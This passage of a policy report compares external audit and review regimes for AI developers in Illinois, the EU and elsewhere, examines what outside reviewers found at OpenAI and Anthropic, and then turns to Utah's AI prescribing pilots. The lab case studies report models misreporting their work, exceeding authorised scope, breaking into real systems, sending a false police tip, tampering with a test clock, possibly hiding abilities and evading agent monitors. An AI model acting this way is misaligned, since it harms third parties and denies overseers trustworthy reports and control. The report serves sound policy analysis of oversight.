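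The independence rules are stricter. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to avoid offending the client, and Section 10 does not require developers to change auditors after a set period.

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They may require the auditor to read sensitive material on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents that would help someone steal a model, but they could make it hard for an auditor to check a complicated analysis properly.

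Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. It may still apply these redactions when officials ask to see the report. Another section exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but Section 10 gives officials no clear right to do so. The attorney general may therefore have to rely on a report the developer has redacted when deciding whether to sue that developer.

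The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fines alone will not deter the largest developers, though bad publicity from a published report might. An unfavourable audit does not stop a release under the Act, and the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

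### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resemble the Illinois law but require no audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that large developers in those states must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them. The law firm calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer that makes little use of third parties could presumably comply by saying so.

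This gap in review applies to every developer. California doesn't require an audit of a developer with no record or of the market leader, so neither state exempts developers on the basis of competence. Disclosure may still shame a company into hiring evaluators, especially if its competitors already have.

Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal regime instead, if the state considers that regime equivalent. The federal rules would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. This would spare a developer a second audit, regardless of its reputation. The Act calls for those federal audits to cover incident reporting, although the state's own audit does not have to.

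Congress has not yet created such a regime. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill uses the same threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. In November, one of its sponsors published an outline of a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but the full text was not yet public.

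The main industry argument in this dispute is about cost. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and predates the Illinois Act, so it is poor evidence about the cost of one annual audit. A federal law with an equally strict audit would also eliminate the real expense of conflicting state rules.

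The federal government can also review a model before its release if the developer agrees. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which advanced systems count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a way for developers to submit them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The government could then examine the model itself, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do. But because the scheme is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to take part.

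### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

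Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
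3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the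 auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

The companies also keep most of the important choices. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. Each company can pick its own auditor without government approval. The "external auditor or evaluator" could be a specialist team that attacks the model for a month or an accounting firm that reads policies for a week. The accord also lacks even modest rules on financial interests and payment like those in Illinois.

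The audit is also narrow. It checks whether controls work "as intended", so a company can pass with controls that were designed to do too little. For example, a monitoring system designed to catch half of a model's hacking attempts would pass if it caught half. The Illinois audit has the same weakness.

The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing". His concern is reasonable because the accord has no penalties. The accord could still help if it creates paid work for auditors before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, or if Congress later turns it into law, which the signatories suggest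 "may make sense".

The accord does not support a competence exemption either. Its signatories include some of the most experienced and best-funded AI companies, and all of them accepted that their internal teams should have an outside check. They gave up little by accepting this, so it is weak evidence of what they believe, but it would be awkward for any of them to argue now that a good internal team makes outside review unnecessary.

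### Which systems developers may assess themselves in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets many developers assess their own products. Under Article 43, a "high-risk" AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For some systems, the developer must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

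| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The developer |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied the recognised technical standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body, or a public authority for systems that police and migration authorities will use |
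| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for biometrics and the other listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of these categories depends on the developer's age, size or record. A start-up may assess its first recruitment tool itself, just as a company with thirty years in the business may. According to the Act's preamble, the EU limited external review because professional certifiers still had limited experience in this field and because the risks differ from those of ordinary products. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering whether notified bodies have the capacity for it.

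Article 43 lets even a complete novice assess its own system for ranking job applicants, whereas a competence exemption at least requires some evidence that the developer can do the job. The novice must still run a quality management system and keep technical records, and authorities can inspect the product once it is on sale. These safeguards are useful, but the inspection may come only after the system has turned people down for jobs.

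Frontier developers are mostly subject to a different part of the Act. A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system, so Article 43 applies to its developer only if the developer also sells a system for one of the high-risk uses.

### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to the public from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from industry and others. Developers that don't sign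 the code must still meet the duties.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. This goes further than Illinois, since the outside evaluators examine the model. The Code exempts a company from this commitment if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

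#### Similarly safe or safer models

The reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with the company concluding that its risk was acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office. The company then compares the new model with it for the same risk. Three conditions must hold:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
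- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

This exemption is based mainly on the product, and it is sensible in many cases. Suppose a developer has an outside team test a large model and later releases a smaller, cheaper version that does worse on every relevant benchmark. A second full evaluation would probably discover little, and the evaluators could spend the time on something new. A company's most capable new model would usually fail the benchmark condition, however many safe models the company had released before. Harrison.ai's proposal, by contrast, would have let one clearance cover later products that did quite different things.

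The Code's comparison is closer to the FDA's ordinary 510(k) process, except that the FDA examines the evidence and can reject it before the device goes on sale. Under the Code, the developer makes the comparison and acts on the result, although the AI Office can challenge it later.

Two of the conditions also depend on what the developer foresees or knows. A careless company will know of fewer troubling differences than one that searches hard for them, so it may find the exemption easier to claim. The benchmark condition is more objective but subject to chance. For example, if the reference model would get 60% right on an unlimited supply of questions and the new model 66%, and each answers a separate random set of 200, the new model will score no higher about one time in nine. Using several benchmarks reduces this risk, because the new model has to meet the condition on all of them.

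A company's track record affects its choice of reference model. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards to make a fair comparison. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about any model it built itself, so an established company usually has a reference model ready. A newcomer has to find another developer's model that it can learn enough about.

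The assumption is only partly justified. A developer has the model's weights, training data and records, which outsiders often lack. Such access helped in the hidden-objective experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe, but the team still had to search for the objective. A developer may not have used its access to find out how its model tends to behave, and many of a model's tendencies emerge in training without the developer intending them.

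So the exemption is based on the product, though one step relies on presuming that the developer is competent. That presumption would matter much less if someone outside the company confirmed the comparison. An evaluator could rerun the benchmarks and look for undisclosed differences in far less time than a full evaluation takes. The AI Office could also order full evaluations of a random sample of exempt models to check whether the developers' comparisons were right.

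#### When no evaluator is available

The other exemption applies when a company cannot find adequately qualified evaluators, regardless of how safe its model is. The company must start looking early, and the Code's example is a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may go ahead without external evaluation, but it must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

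Some provision like this is probably necessary while evaluators are scarce, since otherwise a shortage could block every release. But the developer judges whether the candidates are good enough. It could set very demanding requirements, offer little money, or insist on a start date that no serious team could meet. The Code also lets the developer decide how much the uncertainty matters, and it has nothing like the output floor for banks. A fixed consequence would be harder to manipulate. For example, a company without an external evaluation could be required to treat its model as one level more dangerous than its own tests indicated.

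A developer may also be able to use the two exemptions together. The Code appears to let a model serve as a reference even if its developer could not find an evaluator for it. The developer could then skip external evaluation of later models that were no more capable, because they were similar to a model that no outsider had tested.

#### Objections from industry

Technology companies and their trade groups objected to external evaluation while the Code was being drafted. One legal objection was that making external testing the default arguably adds to the AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate these models but mentions both internal and independent external testing in its preamble. This is a fair point about the text, but it is less troubling because companies can decline to sign the Code, provided that the Commission accepts other good evidence of compliance from companies that don't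 sign.

Companies also worry about secrecy and delay. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help with weapons may learn dangerous information, and a leak could damage the developer. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security, and a company could also use on-site review of the kind Illinois allows. The objection about delay is stronger when a new model adds little risk, and the "similarly safe or safer" exemption covers that case. For a model with a new dangerous capability, a delay of a few weeks for outside testing seems reasonable.

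The shortage of qualified evaluators is the most serious practical objection to requiring external review. But this objection is partly circular, because few people will train as evaluators or invest in secure facilities if developers do not have to hire them. A commitment to external review with a temporary exemption is a reasonable start, as long as the exemption becomes harder to use as more evaluators become available.

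### Internal use and research

All these rules are weaker for models that stay inside the company. In Illinois, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, even if they use it for months. The law does still require a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including a model's circumvention of oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The annual audit should establish whether the developer did both, but it may come many months after a problem begins.

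The EU AI Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the market. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. University researchers clearly benefit from this exemption, but it is less clear how it would apply to a frontier developer whose unreleased model designs and runs experiments for its next model.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, identifies three weaknesses in how American and European rules treat AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. The rules' scope is unclear and may leave these systems out, assessments happen at a single point in time although the systems keep changing, and regulators depend on companies for information about them. A competent developer may manage its internal models well, but outsiders have little chance to find out whether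 it does. The danger also extends beyond the developer's own staff and property, since the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment.

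## Leading AI laboratories: what their own checks and outside reviewers found

OpenAI and Anthropic would pass almost any test of experience, resources or technical skill. If competence could justify exempting any AI developer from external review, it would justify exempting companies like these, so it matters whether outsiders still find problems that the companies' own teams missed.

The companies themselves see some use for outside reviewers. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, argued that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. Outsiders can confirm a company's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also retest the model using their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks.

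Testing by different methods is the most relevant of these to exemptions based on competence. A company that has overlooked a danger will probably have no test for it, and an outsider who only repeats the company's tests will overlook it too. Since the Forum accepts that new methods are valuable, its position doesn't support excusing skilled developers from review. But the Forum would let each developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how thorough their review should be. It also warns that few organisations can do this work well.

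### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex work, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

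This is good evidence that internal checks can work. The tests found a problem before release, and OpenAI acted on it a day before its annual developer conference, at a commercial cost. The model was better in some ways, so a company that cared only about sales could have called it an improvement.

It is harder to say how much the episode tells us about OpenAI's checks in general. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were. OpenAI may also have applied a stricter standard than it normally would, because it was under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had breached Hugging Face in July, and a week before the announcement it had said it would temporarily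 stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. Above all, a shelved model is a case where the tests worked. If they had missed a problem in another model, OpenAI would have released that model, and the problem might still be unknown.

### What Anthropic's searches missed

Anthropic has published more about its own failures than most companies would. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models were in fact connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the earliest incident dated from April, and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach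 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in each test, to find these incidents. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic said in September that its staff had come across the transcripts of that incident in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was going to investigate the incidents. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident without an outside investigation to prepare for, and a count of the problems that external reviewers find would omit this benefit.

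Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents but no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, though Claude was checking other Claude models and could make the same mistakes. Anthropic also found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the worst incident.

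Anthropic's first interpretation was also wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had concluded that the models were reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and that the company had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. To their credit, Anthropic's own staff made this correction, but for several weeks the public had only the first version, which was more comfortable for the company.

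On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes less serious cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server or worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the real one. This happened several times, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

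The case that drew most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention ordinary forms. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

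Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. That seems right for the tip, which the police system marked as spam and never passed to detectives. But Anthropic's checks played no part in stopping it, and a detective who received it might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations and tested new blocking tools on the reported cases, and that the tools blocked every one. This shows that the tools would stop a repeat of these cases, but it is weak evidence that they would stop new ones, because Anthropic already knew what they had to catch.

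### Tests by a rival and by governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's released models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to defeat their safeguards, made things up or schemed against their users. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on two of its own models. Both used the API that ordinary developers use, but each company relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the other's tests.

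A rival developer is an unusually capable evaluator, and its testers did not build the model. But Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with it. The models tested were already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped their release. A rival may also want to embarrass its competitor, or may go easy on a competitor that is about to publish results on the rival's own models.

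Government evaluators have fewer commercial reasons to slant their findings. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for using a computer on a person's behalf. Its team included experts in conventional cybersecurity and in AI agents, and had early access to the product before testing the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities, which its team at first thought attackers could not exploit. OpenAI had also done its own security testing, so this is a fairly clear case of outside review adding to a developer's own checks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that government researchers also found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities at Anthropic.

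CAISI's team would have reported two flaws as harmless if it had stopped after its first analysis. It later changed its mind, which is relevant to how long reviews should last.

### METR's reviews inside the companies

METR has had deeper access than the evaluators in the cross-company exercise because its staff have worked inside both companies. Two of its reviews tested the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR (2026) found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, but none severely undermined the main claims in the company's published assessment of sabotage risk. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI that could have let agents avoid monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

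Of METR's other two investigations, one looked into the Hugging Face breach and the other covers Anthropic's four break-ins. METR and Anthropic had agreed on the second by September.

| Subject of the review | Reviewers | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring | One from METR | Three weeks | Relevant internal systems and information, with staff to answer questions |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | One each from METR and Redwood | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
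| OpenAI's Hugging Face breach | Two from METR and one from Redwood | Six days | Agreed questions, and no queries to the main model |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Not announced | Eight weeks, which both sides can extend | Transcripts, including some from other periods, and staff who may share confidential information |

These reviews were small. The review of OpenAI's monitoring took about six person-weeks, roughly a seventh of the lowest estimate for expert red-teaming that Stein and colleagues collected. METR had a narrower task, but two people still quickly found new flaws in a system that OpenAI's engineers knew much better. The Anthropic result is more mixed. METR found things the company had missed but judged that its main safety claims held up, so a reader who had simply trusted Anthropic would not have been badly wrong.

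The public learns much less from outside reviews than the companies do. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The terms were better in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

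Reviewers in this position are only partly independent. They reach their own conclusions and have published unwelcome ones, but they need the company's permission to come back. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. This would improve the evidence, but evaluators would still depend on the company, because it can withdraw access that it has volunteered.

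### Evaluators' mistakes and blind spots

Outsiders also make serious errors. An outside partner built the test environments in which Anthropic's models reached the internet. Despite both sides' expertise, a misunderstanding between them left the connection open. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. A setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so the result may overstate what they could do from the intended starting point. The institute disclosed the error, so readers can take it into account.

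An external test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In an earlier test, the same institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm, and that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for a time after its own incidents.

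The concern about leaks that companies raised over the European Code has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds a frontier developer's code or unreleased models is an attractive target, and few nonprofits can match a large company's security. Having evaluators work on site with company computers, as at OpenAI, reduces this risk.

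Limited access can make evaluators miss dangers. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search came from six runs among about 141,000 transcripts. An outsider who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic could search them all because it held the records, and an outsider with the same access could have done so.

Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of the break-ins because it had never included an exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When the company later built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who had thought of the exercise beforehand would have had a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour within two attempts. The model may behave differently on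 real systems, but the result suggests that Anthropic lacked the right idea more than computing power or staff. This is the best argument for review by several outside groups with different backgrounds, even when each has far fewer resources than the developer.

Even a well-designed test may not be enough if the model behaves differently when tested. METR spent three weeks testing OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025 and found that it cheated on about 1–2% of test cases, for example by tampering with the clock that timed its work. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports METR's warning that conventional tests could no longer reliably detect such risks, since a model might hide its abilities during testing. Internal teams face the same problem, but they can keep monitoring a model after the outside evaluation ends.

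### How often outsiders add something

METR's two reviews of monitoring and CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent all found new vulnerabilities. If outsiders had only a 30% chance of finding something new each time, they would succeed in all three less than 3% of the time. But the three probably aren't a fair sample. Nobody outside the companies knows how many reviews have gone unannounced. A company may think a review that found nothing is too dull to publicise, and may prefer to keep quiet about one that went very badly.

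Companies also chose to allow most of the reviews. METR lists ten reviews of particular models, reports or methods between October 2025 and November 2026, seven concerning Anthropic and three concerning OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta took part in a broader METR study of what AI systems could get away with inside the companies that develop them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The companies that invite reviewers may be the ones with the least to hide, in which case outsiders would find more problems at other companies. They may also steer reviewers towards the areas they feel most confident about. The Illinois audits and the White House accord will make some outside checks more regular, but developers will still pick the auditors.

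These cases also include no comparison group of inexperienced developers, so they don't rule out that a new company would miss ten times as many problems as OpenAI or Anthropic. That would be a good reason to review the new company first. It would justify exempting the experienced developers only if their remaining problems were too few or too minor to be worth looking for, and the published reviews suggest they are not.

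Nobody has measured how often outside reviewers find something a company missed, but the two could estimate it with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a company knows of 40 flaws in a system and doesn't tell the reviewers about them. The reviewers find 10, including 7 the company already knew. That suggests the company had found about 70% of all the flaws, so the total is about 57. Together they have found 43, leaving about 14 that neither has found. If the company had known only 2 of the reviewers' 10, the estimated total would be 200, and the company would have found only about 20% of them.

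The estimate would be rough. Some flaws are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes the remaining number look too small. If reviewers deliberately search where the company has not looked, the overlap shrinks and the remaining number looks too large. Trivial and dangerous flaws also count equally, so reviewers would need to estimate the serious ones separately. They would also have to record the known flaws they rediscover, which are easy to leave out of a report because the company learns nothing new from them. A company could publish the three counts without describing any of the flaws.

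## Deployers: supervised trials and access by credential

Even a well-tested model can do harm if the organisation using it gives it the wrong task or lets someone steal access to it, so regulators and developers also have to decide how far to trust deployers. Utah initially has physicians check every prescription an AI system writes, then has them check fewer as results come in. Anthropic and OpenAI give some customers models with fewer safeguards, largely because of who those customers are and what they say they will do. Many hospitals have adopted prediction software based on the vendor's own figures.

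### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah normally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the profession approves. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement to do so lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began treating patients under such an agreement on 5 October 2026. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the app scores a patient's acne from photographs taken at five angles, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Some patients, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne, trigger a "hard stop", which blocks the prescription or refers them to a physician.

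An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, started in January 2026. Its AI renews only prescriptions that a clinician has already written, but it covers far more drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review much like Nolla's.

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
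|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Eight topical acne medicines, including first prescriptions | Renewals of about 190 drugs |
| Physicians approve each prescription beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients (later 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs) |
| Physicians review each prescription afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | At least 10%, monthly | 5–10%, monthly |
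| Standard for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops | Agreement and other measures, with no pass mark in the original agreement |

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to have technical expertise and financial resources, but these don't shorten the review, and neither did its record. The company told the state that it had handled more than 14 million chats, and cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug, and Utah sensibly asked for evidence on the second task.

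The first results suggest why physician review was worthwhile. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the others. If the AI had worked alone, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a physician wasn't yet ready to approve.

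This is well below the 99.2% in Doctronic's study and would also fail Nolla's 95% standard. This doesn't mean the system is dangerous. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says nobody had reported a serious safety incident and Doctronic rated the disagreements as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The AI also erred towards caution, since physicians thought 31% of its referrals were unnecessary. But the agreement sets no pass mark, so the office has to decide after seeing the results whether 91% is good enough.

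Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure of safety, because the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, it and the physician could agree on the wrong answer.

### What a few hundred cases can reveal

One hundred cases are enough to expose a bad system but too few to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If Nolla's AI agreed with physicians 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in its first 100 cases.

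The rule on hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because it tests the AI only when an unsuitable patient turns up. Suppose five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop. An AI that misses 20% of such patients on average would still catch all five about a third of the time. The state could learn much more by testing the AI on a few hundred invented patients who should all be refused.

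Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a prescription seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients is injured and a 61% chance that none of the first 500 is, so an error-free trial of this size is weak evidence about such harms. The trial may also miss slow harms, since a patient who needed a kidney test before a 90-day renewal might fall ill after the pilot has moved on.

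Most of the reassurance about Nolla comes from the choice of drugs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. The reasoning behind a low-risk exemption is that side effects like these are mild.

Doctronic's list is more worrying because it includes blood thinners such as apixaban, where a missed interaction can cause serious bleeding. Under the original rule, physicians could have stopped approving renewals in advance after 250 patients, even if only three took a blood thinner. The state later required 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs and removed two drugs from the list. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the AI could renew every drug on the list alone.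 This is an improvement, although a group can still contain both easy and difficult drugs.

Longer trials also have drawbacks. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. People who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

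### Who judges the results, and when review tightens

Doctronic reports its own agreement rates to the state each month and analysed the disagreements itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies the key figures and must approve any move to lighter review. But ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme in July was a doctor.

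The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the pilot only after the state had made the agreement. The letter asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because physicians were still reviewing every refill. That answers the board's concern about the first phase, but not its concern about the later phase, when the AI authorises refills independently.

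The state has since involved clinicians more. According to HealthDay, Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. Outside clinicians also vet new proposals, although TechBuzz News reports they are unpaid and have about a week to comment on documents of 20 to 50 pages. The state plans to add technical and clinical vetting by third-party evaluators.

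In pilots like Nolla's, review tightens after a serious failure. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription. This is much better than a standing exemption, but it works only if a patient or clinician connects the injury with the prescription and the company reports it.

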